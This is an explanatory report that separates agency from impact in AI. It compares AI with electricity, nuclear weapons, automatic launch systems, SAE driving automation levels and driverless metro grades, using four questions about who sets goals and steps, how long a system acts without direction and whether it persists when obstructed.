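# Agency and impact as separate measures of advanced AI

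## What agency and impact mean, and how they can differ

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing its own actions. Impact is how much a technology changes the economy, military power or society across all its uses. Something can have a lot of one and little of the other. Electricity transformed industry but doesn't pursue goals. It is the usual example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. A stray cat does pursue goals, with no noticeable effect on the economy. Writers on AI often treat agency and impact together because the future systems that most concern them would have a great deal of both.

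The difference matters when people ask whether AI is unlike earlier technologies. Machines that do only what their owners tell them could still cause mass unemployment or shift the military balance. Other worries require agency, such as Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could disempower humanity. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* groups his opening premises into the claim that advanced systems will be agentic and strategically aware.

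### The basic terms

An agent is a system with some agency. Chai and Railton use "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process (*Agency in Humans and AI*, University of Michigan working paper, 2025, updated July 2026). Software companies use "AI agent" more loosely, for a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to predict and produce more) that can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Products called AI agents differ considerably in how much they decide for themselves.

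Autonomy is how far a system acts without direction or approval from a person. It is only one part of agency. A music box, once wound, plays to the end without help but pursues no goal. Autonomy is also partly a design decision, because developers can choose how much of the work a user must direct for a system with given capabilities. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* therefore defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement.

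Capability is how well a system performs the tasks it is given. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the structures of proteins, is highly capable in its field. Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count it as an agent, since it takes no action beyond prediction. Capability also differs from impact, which depends on how many people use a technology and what they use it for, so a highly capable program that nobody uses has no impact.

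### What makes something an agent

Philosophers have traditionally explained action through beliefs and desires. For example, a woman goes to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is milk inside. Her desire and belief together give her a reason to go, and they cause her to go. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a philosophical paper on which AI systems are agents, Dung cites Donald Davidson for this conception and explains that it is demanding because the reasons have to belong to the agent. The woman's brain also computes how to move her hand, but those computations do not count as her reasons because she does not experience them and cannot reflect on them. Some versions also require the agent to be able to consider a reason as a reason, and then endorse or reject it.

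It is an open question whether any machine meets this standard. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, already act for reasons, because they represent which states their actions lead to and how valuable those states are, and choose accordingly. Dung replies that this shows only that the systems calculate the value of outcomes, which is not enough for them to have reasons of their own.

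Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a less demanding test of agency, which requires no particular inner state. An observer takes the stance by treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals. On Dennett's account, the system has those goals if treating it this way helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. For example, it helps a person playing against a chess program to suppose that the program wants to capture her queen. Supposing that a pocket calculator wants correct answers adds nothing, because the calculator doesn't keep seeking out or restoring any state.

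An obvious objection is that goals would then exist only in the observer's mind. Dung, following Dennett's later work, answers that the patterns in the behaviour are objective, even though an observer needs the stance to identify them. A more awkward limitation is that bacteria, chess programs and people all qualify, and the stance does little to distinguish them.

Accounts with several dimensions keep the low threshold and grade what lies above it. Dung uses five:

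- Goal-directedness: the system seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them after a disturbance. Bacteria do this much. At a higher level the system represents the value of outcomes and the links between actions and outcomes, and picks the action with the highest expected value. A system that runs on habit has learned only which actions tend to pay off.
- Autonomy: the system starts its own activity. A television does nothing until someone switches it on, and ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. High autonomy, for Dung, also requires the system to learn about the world instead of relying on what its designer built in.
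- Efficacy: the system affects the world without anyone's mediation. A language model that only produces text has none, since a person must act on the text. A system that acts while a person supervises and corrects it has a little.
- Planning: the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time. It has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching only because they lead to others.
- Intentionality: the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, which is roughly the traditional standard.

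Researchers can tell habit from the higher kind of goal-directedness by training an animal to work for a food and then making the food unattractive. An animal that works out the value of outcomes then puts in less effort, while one acting from habit keeps working.

Goal-directedness is the foundation of the scheme. A robot that selects its movements at random may need no help from anyone, but Dung does not count it as an agent because its independence serves no purpose. The other four dimensions can vary independently of each other. If system A has degrees *a*₁ to *a*₅ on the five dimensions and system B has degrees *b*₁ to *b*₅, then strictly speaking A has more agency than B only if *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ on every dimension and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ on at least one. Many pairs of systems fail this condition in both directions, so they can be compared only on a particular dimension.

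Chai and Railton give a similar account based on seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to the available behaviours, deciding, planning and self-monitoring, learning from feedback, and doing these things without outside control. Each agent has a profile across the seven. A motion-sensitive light switch, with its fixed response, has almost no agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and checks the floor for dust has a little. So does a sponge larva, which cannot plan but swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A grain of sand in the same current might follow the same path as the larva and still have no agency, because nothing in the grain directs the movement toward a result.

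The two lists are organized differently. For example, Dung includes learning under autonomy, while Chai and Railton list it separately. Dung defends the five items as useful for comparing animals and machines, so a different purpose could justify a different list.

### Two axes

Agency and impact should be measured separately if each can be high while the other is low, and everyday examples show that they can. A household thermostat has little of either, since it holds a room at a temperature someone else chose, by one fixed means. A mouse has far more agency because it finds food, avoids cats and learns which cupboards to revisit, but it makes little difference to the wider world. A large hydroelectric dam can power a region and flood a valley, but it pursues no goals of its own, and engineers and operators choose every purpose it serves.

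An army at war has high agency and high impact. Its soldiers are agents, but Chai and Railton argue that an organised group can also be an agent in its own right. Corporations and public institutions outlive their members, own property that no individual member owns, and are held responsible as units when they break the law. Armies fit this description well enough.

The examples depend on whether one compares individuals or whole populations. A single thermostat matters little, but all the thermostats in a country affect its fuel consumption, and mice as a whole destroy a good deal of grain. More copies add to impact but not to agency, so a million thermostats are no more agentic than one unless something organises them into a larger system with a goal.

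Agency and impact can be separate measures and still be correlated, as height and weight are. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argue for such a link in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper. They define "agenticness" as how far a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision. They distinguish it from performance on a given task and from the generality of a system's capabilities. They also call it an "impact multiplier", because they expect the effects of AI in general to come sooner and more strongly as agenticness increases. In their hypothetical example, a tool that only classifies scans makes a radiologist slightly more efficient, whereas one that also compiles reports and asks patients follow-up questions could free time for many more patients. They do not measure the size of the effect.

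Chai and Railton point out that agency can raise capability, because a system that acts learns where its predictions were wrong. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, grew stronger as its developers removed human input. But a system that excels only at board games changes little outside them, so a system can gain agency and capability and still have little impact.

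Several writers have separated agency from knowledge or intelligence, which are both closer to capability than to impact. Beren (2023), in *My rough categorization of AI risk types*, names general knowledge and agency as the ingredients of a dangerous AI and calls them "pretty orthogonal in practice". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had broad knowledge but hardly any goals, while AlphaGo tried to win every game but knew only Go. Barak (2023), in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, argues that intelligence and agency evolved together in humans but need not occur together in machines. Barak's other essay of that year, *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, compares AI with nuclear weapons on their uses, their complexity and the falling cost of building them, but not on agency.

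Other works address impact more directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents limiting a system's knowledge and limiting the scope of its actions as separate safety measures, the second of which reduces its potential impact. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Willison (2025), compares AI models to writing, print and libraries, "cultural technologies" that extend what people can do but are not agents themselves. Her comparison would place AI near the dam on both measures. Shavit and colleagues come closest to using two axes because they discuss both agenticness and impact, but they use agenticness to explain impact and do not rate technologies on each. None of these works plots AI on one axis for agency and another for economic or military impact.

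### The four agency questions

To compare an AI system with a railway or a bomb, we need questions that apply to all three and that an observer can answer largely from outward behaviour. Four such questions are who sets the goal, who chooses the steps, how long the system acts without direction, and whether it persists when obstructed.

The question about goals draws on Chai and Railton, who observe that people still specify the end goals of most present AI systems and leave them free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Animals also form and modify end goals. The question about steps draws on planning, which appears in both the Michigan account and Dung's, and on Shavit and colleagues' condition that nobody has specified an agentic system's behaviour in advance. How long a system works without direction is one way to observe its autonomy. Persistence comes from Dung's minimal goal-directedness,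 which in turn draws on Dennett. On this view, when a system restores a state after a disturbance, an observer has grounds to attribute a goal to it.

The measure of agency leaves out intentionality because finding out whether a machine reflects on its reasons requires special tests or access to its inner workings. It leaves out efficacy because including it would make the measure depend slightly on impact. Shavit and colleagues also grade systems by how hard their goals would be for a human to achieve, but the measure leaves this out too because it is close to grading capability.

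| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Someone else, in full | Someone else sets the broad aim, and the system sets goals beneath it | The system forms or changes its own end goals |
| Who chooses the steps? | People or a fixed rule | The system, from a narrow repertoire | The system, including steps that nobody foresaw |
| How long does it act without direction? | One action at a time, or never | For the length of one task | Across many tasks, or indefinitely |
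| Does it persist when obstructed? | It stops or repeats the same response | It tries other means that it already has | It finds new means |

Each later case is rated low, medium or high on each of the four questions. The ratings are this report's own editorial judgements. They are not added into a total because nobody has established how to weight the questions.

A dam rates low on all four questions. A thermostat rates high on time without direction, because it can run for years untouched, and low on the rest. A mouse rates high on goals, because nobody sets them for it, but only medium on steps and persistence, because much of its behaviour is instinct. An army rates medium on goals, because it takes its war aims from a government, and high on the other three questions. By the rule that Dung applies to the five dimensions, neither the mouse nor the army has more agency than the other.

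## Electricity and nuclear weapons: great impact without agency

Electricity transformed industrial economies, and nuclear weapons transformed relations between the great powers, yet neither pursues any goal. Both are common comparisons for AI. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used, includes them.

### The criteria for a general-purpose technology

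In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three criteria for a general purpose technology. It must be used widely, and it must improve over time, which Jovanovic and Rousseau expect to keep lowering users' costs. It must also have "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example is the electric motor, which let engineers design more efficient factories as well as saving energy.

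Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, separate two parts of pervasiveness, the range of industries that use a technology and the variety of uses they find for it. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, so the screw does not qualify as a general-purpose technology. Computers have more varied uses, such as storing records, calculating statistics and providing entertainment. Electricity is on almost every list of general-purpose technologies, but some lists have grown long enough to include the waterwheel, lasers and mass production. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry that history may be too short for so many separate revolutions.

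### How long electrification took

Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan introduced their light bulbs around 1879, and Edison's first central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. David (1990) estimates that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. The share took roughly two decades to reach half and was nearly 80% in 1929. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* gives a higher figure of 10% for 1900 but a similar one for 1930.

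Productivity rose later still. Economic historians usually measure it as total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined inputs of capital and labour. If output grows at rate *g*ʸ, capital at *g*ᴷ and labour at *g*ᴸ, and owners of capital receive a share α of income, productivity growth is *g*ʸ − α*g*ᴷ − (1 − α)*g*ᴸ. According to David and Wright, productivity growth in American manufacturing stayed below 1% a year for about three decades, then exceeded 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity doubles in about 70 years at 1% annual growth and in about 14 years at 5%.

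Existing factory buildings caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors at first mostly kept the shafts and belts, using each motor to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. That saved little, and tearing down a plant that still worked did not pay. Electricity rates then fell in real terms from about 1914–17, and good investment conditions in the 1920s encouraged firms to build new plants with a separate motor for each machine. Without heavy overhead shafts, these plants could be lightly built and on one floor. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the others.

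David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and workers changed jobs less often, which helped the new plants because they were vulnerable to disruption and needed reliable staff. But productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main categories of manufacturing, as one would expect if a widely used technology was contributing.

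Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, dispute how much of the growth came from inventions of this kind. Total factor productivity is a residual, so any improvement in the workforce that the statistics miss shows up as technical progress. With a fuller measure of workers' education, they estimate that productivity in the private economy grew 1.3% a year in 1899–1941, compared with the standard figure of 1.7%. They attribute just under 40% of this growth to a group of "great inventions" that includes electricity, and reject the claim that spillovers from electricity to other industries drove the rest.

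Electricity's own share must therefore be below 40% on their figures, though that is still large for one technology. Evidence from individual factories is more direct. Damron compared manufacturers in North Carolina in the early 1900s and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

Electricity gave people more options, but people made every decision in this history. Owners chose when to replace a plant, engineers chose where to put the motors, and utilities extended their networks.

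### Measuring the effect of nuclear weapons

The usual measure of a bomb's destructive power is its yield, the energy it releases expressed as a weight of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union detonated in 1961, yielded about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as much.

Yield exaggerates the difference in damage, because a blast spreads in three dimensions and a city covers two. The radius of a given level of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the damaged area grows roughly with its two-thirds power. Analysts therefore compared Cold War arsenals by "equivalent megatonnage", which for *N* warheads of *Y* megatons each is *N* × *Y*^(2/3). Ten one-megaton warheads have an equivalent megatonnage of 10, compared with 4.6 for one ten-megaton warhead. On this measure the Soviet device was about 220 times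 as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb.

A nuclear arsenal's effect on strategy depends less on its total size than on how many warheads would survive an attack. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 1,000 warheads, about 50 will survive on average, enough to destroy dozens of cities. In the 1960s the US Defense Department under Robert McNamara turned this reasoning into a standard by requiring that American forces be able to absorb a Soviet first strike and then destroy roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Beyond that point, more warheads added little deterrence. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war, although historians disagree about how much of this is due to the weapons.

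Governments could foresee much of this. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) notes that all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build a bomb and that its importance to world affairs was clear from the start. The United States spent about $15 million on its programme in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. The uses of general-purpose technologies are much harder to foresee. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines. In the late 1940s, a US Department of Commerce survey estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the whole country's needs.

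### Launch systems that fire automatically

A warhead does nothing until someone launches it. But a government could connect its missiles to a computer that launches them whenever seismometers detect a large explosion and contact with the leadership fails for a set time. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still decided whether to launch, so the fully automatic version is hypothetical.

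Such a system could stand ready for decades without direction, which gives it a high rating for time. Its designers set the goal, and it takes only one step, which a fixed rule determines. If a silo door jams, the system repeats the command or stops. A thermostat gets the same ratings.

Automation means that a machine carries out a step that a person would otherwise have carried out. The machine may or may not have a goal, and one way to find out is to change the circumstances. If an earthquake sets off the seismometers while a power failure cuts the lines to the capital, the retaliation system launches, though nobody has attacked. If an enemy kills the population with a biological weapon, which the sensors cannot register, the system does nothing. Its owners wanted it to retaliate against attacks, but it responds only to its trigger, whether or not an attack has occurred. A system that pursued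 retaliation as a goal would check for other evidence of an attack.

Taking Dennett's intentional stance and saying that the launcher "wants" revenge would not help an observer who knows the launcher's rule, because the rule already predicts everything the launcher does, including its mistakes. Dung's scheme leads to a similar conclusion, since the launcher's independence adds little to its agency without goal-directedness.

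A human crew under strict orders can still question a signal. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. A launcher connected directly to that signal would have fired, and it is dangerous because it cannot make such a judgement.

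An automatic retaliation system's strategic effect depends partly on its lack of judgement, which can be the reason for building one. An attacker might hope that a leader will hesitate or die before ordering retaliation, and an automatic system removes that hope. Engineers could give the system more agency by letting it weigh ambiguous evidence, choose targets and reroute its orders when communication lines fail. It would then rate higher on steps and persistence, but its missiles would be no more powerful.

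### Scales of impact

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, grade the possible impact of AI on three levels. All three require "practically irreversible change", which they define as change that no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

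- Narrowly transformative AI could change one domain irreversibly, such as warfare or education. The historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life and society. A general rise in economic productivity would be one sign of it, and the parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
- Radically transformative AI could also change the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. No single technology is an agreed parallel.

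Placing nuclear weapons on the lowest level is debatable, because they have few uses but a large nuclear war would affect nearly every aspect of life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that breadth and extremity do not always go together, but for practical reasons they concentrate on cases where they do, a simplification that fits nuclear weapons badly.

Ding and Dafoe propose the idea of a general-purpose military transformation, in which a general-purpose technology changes how effectively armed forces turn resources into fighting power. In their account, the technology leads to many different military innovations, raises the productivity of the industries that supply the armed forces, and has its largest effects only after a long delay.

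Electricity is the main case. The French used searchlights against the Prussian army besieging Paris in 1870–71, and by 1898 all the forts in New York harbour had dynamos to power searchlights. The US government bought 1,300 telephone sets for the military in 1905. By 1914, about half the British battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central position. The British also used radio to track German submarines in the First World War.

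Armed forces needed more than a single purchase or invention to benefit fully from electricity. Ding and Dafoe argue that they gain most from a technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and it could not exploit electrification as Britain did. General military backwardness might explain this equally well, so Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which appeared in the same period but is not a general-purpose technology. They report in the 2023 journal version that Russia kept pace with Britain in adopting submarines. This supports their explanation, although the comparison covers only two technologies and two countries.

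| Scheme | What it grades | Electricity | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnahan and Trajtenberg | Spread across sectors, improvement, invention by users | Meets all three criteria | Spread to too few sectors |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Irreversibility, breadth, extremity | Middle level | Lowest level |
| Ding and Dafoe | Variety of military uses, industrial productivity, delay | Shows all three features | Few uses and little effect on industry |

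These criteria concern how widely people use a technology, how much changes as a result and how long the change takes. None concerns agency, so two technologies with the same record of adoption and the same effects would receive the same grade even if only one of them pursued goals.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone come closest to discussing agency when they consider how AI might reach each level. They suggest that offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make decisions from recorded data, might lead to the middle level because it could automate decisions from beginning to end. But they treat this as a possible cause of impact, not as part of the definition. They also allow that many separate AI services could reach even the highest level by together performing most economically relevant tasks, even if no single service were human-level.

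### Comparing AI with electricity and the bomb

| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | How long without direction? | Does it persist when obstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Nuclear warhead | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Automatic launch system | Low | Low | High | Low |

Electricity rates low on every measure of agency because people decide what to power and how to connect it, and a motor stops when someone opens the switch or the wire breaks. Some equipment on a modern grid corrects itself. For example, a turbine's governor adjusts the power to hold the frequency steady, but this gives it only about as much agency as a thermostat.

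AI resembles electricity in its breadth of use and in the need to reorganise work around it. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had large effects on productivity after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also draw on electricity in arguing that AI is a normal technology. The lag could be shorter for AI, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest might spread faster because so many existing information systems can incorporate it.

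Agency could affect the lag too. Engineers and managers took decades to work out how to design an electric factory. An AI system that could plan might do some of the equivalent work itself, but the history of electrification offers no evidence on how much time that would save. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies gradually, but argues that AI could also be a "revolutionary technology" if it eventually replaces people.

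Nuclear weapons show better than electricity how a technology can permanently change the calculations of rival states, and how much governments will spend when they expect this, but they are a poor guide to how widely AI can be used. Ding and Dafoe object that much writing on military AI treats it as a narrow advance like the bomb. Ord adds that AI is not itself a weapon, and that companies may develop it, whereas governments built the bomb.

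The owners of nuclear weapons make all the decisions about using them, so controls can focus on who has the weapons and who may order their use. Yuval Noah Harari says that AI, unlike the atom bomb, can make decisions. If an AI system chose its own steps, its owner's intentions would be a less reliable guide to what it would do.

The Institute for Law & AI classifies "nuclear weapons" and "the new electricity" as descriptions of how people use AI, and "agent" and "autonomous system" as descriptions of how AI works. The same AI system can fit both kinds of description, so AI could be called the new electricity whether or not it is an agent.

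## Automation levels for cars and trains

Engineers grade cars and urban trains by automation level, which specifies the parts of a fixed task that a machine performs in place of a human operator. The levels rise as the driver does less, but they measure how the task is divided between person and machine rather than the machine's agency.

### How SAE defines the six levels

The best-known scale for cars is J3016, which SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in January 2014. A joint working group of SAE and the International Organization for Standardization prepared the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The scale has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and three ideas define them.

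The "dynamic driving task" is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It has six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other road users. The definition excludes strategic decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

The "fallback" is the response when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions it can handle. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

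The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the system to work in. These can include road types, speeds, weather, times of day and geographical boundaries. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
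|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

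To rank above level 0, a system must perform its part of the driving continuously and respond to what happens on the road. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car that has it can still be at level 0. Conventional cruise control is also at level 0 because it holds a speed regardless of the car in front. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from that car, is at level 1.

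A level applies to a feature, not to a whole vehicle. The same car could have level 1 adaptive cruise control, a level 3 system for traffic jams and a level 4 parking system. The level in use at any moment depends on which features the driver has switched on.

### One journey at each level

Suppose a woman travels from her house in a suburb to an office in the city. Most of the route is motorway, and a crash has blocked two of its lanes.

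At level 0, the human driver does all the driving. The car may warn her about stopped traffic or brake in an emergency, but she is still responsible for noticing the traffic.

At level 1, adaptive cruise control maintains the distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. The driver has to brake if the system doesn't slow the car enough on a bend, and also has to notice and respond to a crash ahead.

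At level 2 the system both steers and controls the speed. The person at the wheel may have little to do with her hands and feet, but she is still the driver. The system recognises only some objects and events, so she must watch the road throughout and correct its mistakes.

At level 3 the system performs the whole driving task in the queue, and she no longer has to supervise it. The system can't handle the crash scene, so when the car reaches it, the system issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she takes over. She then steers around the wreckage. If she has improperly fallen asleep, she is still the person who should take over. The car may have a separate emergency function that stops it in its lane, but level 3 doesn't require one.

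At level 4 she is a passenger on the motorway and can sleep. If one of the system's computers fails, a backup can bring the car to a safe stop. The car may alert her to take the wheel before the exit, because the system's domain does not include city streets. If she sleeps through the alert, the car stops safely instead of taking her to the office.

At level 5, the passenger enters the address and the car drives from door to door. It can drive on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled person could manage in an ordinary car. In a white-out snowstorm, it would pull over and wait. SAE International allows legal or commercial limits, so a car that could drive anywhere in North America would still be at level 5 if its maker kept it within the United States.

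At level 3 the system takes over watching the road, and at level 4 it also takes over the fallback. A level 5 system does the same work as a level 4 system, without restrictions on where and when it can operate. The woman chooses the office as her destination in all six versions.

### What the level numbers measure

SAE International acknowledges that, for simplicity, its scale combines two separate variables, the system's role and the conditions in which it can perform that role (its domain). A full description of a feature therefore needs both its level and its domain, except at levels 0 and 5. "Level 4" alone could describe a parking system for a single garage or a taxi that covers an entire city.

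The numbers are also labels rather than quantities. According to the standard, level 4 is not necessarily better or more sophisticated than level 3, and level 2.5 has no meaning. People usually talk about the levels differently, as stages in the industry's progress towards level 5.

Manufacturers assign a feature's level according to what they designed it to do, so no set of tests can conclusively establish the level. A system designed for level 5 is still level 5 if it meets a road it cannot handle, and a prototype designed for level 4 is still level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The four agency questions, by contrast, depend on what a system does, so poor performance could change the answers.

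### Why SAE avoids the word "autonomous"

SAE International first published its automation levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), which gave detailed definitions only for the three highest levels. SAE noted at the time that the press and legislators used "autonomous" and "self-driving" for some or all of the levels. The 2021 edition deprecates both terms, along with "unmanned" and "robotic".

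Researchers in robotics and AI originally used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but the word later became a synonym for "automated". The later usage hides whether a car relies on outside help, such as data from other vehicles or a control centre. SAE International calls a system that depends on such help for important functions "cooperative".

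People also use "autonomous" inconsistently. Some reserve it for level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American state laws set the threshold at about level 3.

The reason most relevant to agency comes from law, where autonomy means the capacity for self-government. The standard states that even the most advanced driving systems lack this capacity, because they "operate based on algorithms and otherwise obey the commands of users". The point about algorithms proves little, since it would rule out autonomy for any possible computer program. Obedience is a better reason, because a car that drives to whatever address its passenger enters does not govern itself, however well it drives.

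Autonomy in the weaker sense of acting without a person's direction or approval comes in degrees, and an engaged level 4 system has a good deal of it during a trip. The level numbers therefore partly measure one dimension of agency. SAE's objection shows why a system can score high on that dimension without having any influence over its goal.

### Grades of automation on urban railways

Urban railways have a similar scale in IEC 62290, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its first part was published in 2006 and revised in 2014 and 2025. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025) defines a grade of automation (GoA) by how staff and the system share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train. The grades run from 1 to 4. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges* traces them to the International Association of Public Transport (UITP) and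 notes that some people add a grade 0 for trams driven entirely by sight.

At grade 1, a driver controls the train from the cab, but automatic protection can stop it if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes grade 2 as automatic driving between stations with a driver still in the cab. The driver starts the train and checks that the track is clear, and may also operate the doors. London's Victoria line has worked much like this since it opened in 1968.

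At grade 3, nobody has to sit at the front, but a member of staff travels on the train, usually to supervise the doors and deal with emergencies, as on London's Docklands Light Railway. Grade 4 trains can run without any staff on board.

| Function | GoA 1: manual | GoA 2: semi-automated | GoA 3: driverless | GoA 4: unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping trains apart and within speed limits | Driver, with automatic protection | System | System | System |
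| Accelerating and braking | Driver | System | System | System |
| Guarding against obstacles and people on the track | Driver | Driver | System | System |
| Supervising doors and departure | Driver | Usually the driver | Attendant | System |
| Putting trains into and out of service | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting and handling emergencies | Driver | Driver | Attendant | System, with control-centre staff |

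The last row shows that a railway with unattended trains still has staff. People in a control centre watch the line, speak to passengers and send help, while others plan the timetable and maintain the equipment. Grade 4 removes staff only from the routine operation of each train.

### The first driverless metros

The earliest driverless passenger lines were short and carried people around sites such as airports. The airport in Tampa, Florida, opened one in 1971. Kobe in Japan opened the Port Liner, an automated line on rubber tyres, in February 1981, and Lille in France followed with a driverless metro in 1983. Either can be called the first driverless metro, depending on whether a light automated line such as Kobe's counts as one.

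Later projects automated heavier trains and older railways. Paris opened the automatic line 14 in 1998. It then converted line 1, which dates from 1900, and ran only driverless trains on it from the end of 2012. UITP counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities in 2018, totalling just over 1,000 kilometres. More have opened since, many in China.

These trains therefore reached the top grade decades before the recent advances in AI. When the Lille metro opened in 1983, no computer could have driven a car through the city's streets.

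### Why a closed track makes the top grade easier

IEC 62290 applies to urban transport on a guideway that is separate from general road and pedestrian traffic. The rails or guide beams do the steering, so the system mainly has to control the train's position and speed along a line. It also receives the positions of the other trains, either from the trains themselves or from trackside equipment that detects them.

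The basic calculation is short. A "movement authority" gives the train permission to run as far as a particular point. If that point is *d* metres ahead and the train can brake at *a* metres per second squared, its speed *v* must satisfy

*v*² / 2*a* ≤ *d*, or equivalently *v* ≤ √(2*ad*).

A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can travel at up to 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, when it is 200 metres from the limit. At 50 metres, the maximum is 36 km/h. Real systems leave a margin for reaction time, slippery rails and equipment failures. The calculation is the same whether the limit protects another train, a station or a set of points, so it doesn't require that information.

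Main-line railways in Europe separate driving from safety even more explicitly. The European Union Agency for Railways' *ATO operational requirements* (2024) states that automatic train operation, which drives the train and keeps it near its timetable, is not safety-critical. It assigns any safety requirements to other systems, such as the European signalling system that supervises the train's speed. The driving system can be fairly simple because a separate system will stop the train if the driving system makes a dangerous mistake.

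IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), a companion standard on safety, sets out requirements to compensate for the missing driver or attendant. For example, engineers have to keep passengers from falling onto the track or make sure that the train stops if they do. Lille installed doors along its platform edges, while Vancouver's SkyTrain uses sensors that detect people on the track.

Roads offer little of this protection. A car also has to stop within the clear space ahead, but that space can disappear when a child steps off the kerb or another driver changes lanes. The system has to recognise these people and predict what they will do. Railways reach high grades of automation largely by preventing such events near the train.

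The SAE levels follow the same pattern. SAE International observes that level 4 vehicles have run for decades as people movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses. A level 3 system for open roads in bad weather has a lower number but needs much better technology. SAE's scale does not cover vehicles that run only on rails, but if it did, an unattended metro train would be at level 4 because it works only on its own line.

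### Applying the agency questions

| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | How long without direction? | Does it persist when obstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 car | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Unattended train | Low | Low | High | Low |

A level 5 car rates low on goals because its user supplies the destination. It chooses its own steps, such as when to brake or overtake, but these are familiar driving maneuvers. It acts without direction for a whole trip. It rates medium on persistence because it can take another road if one is closed, and it stops safely if it cannot continue.

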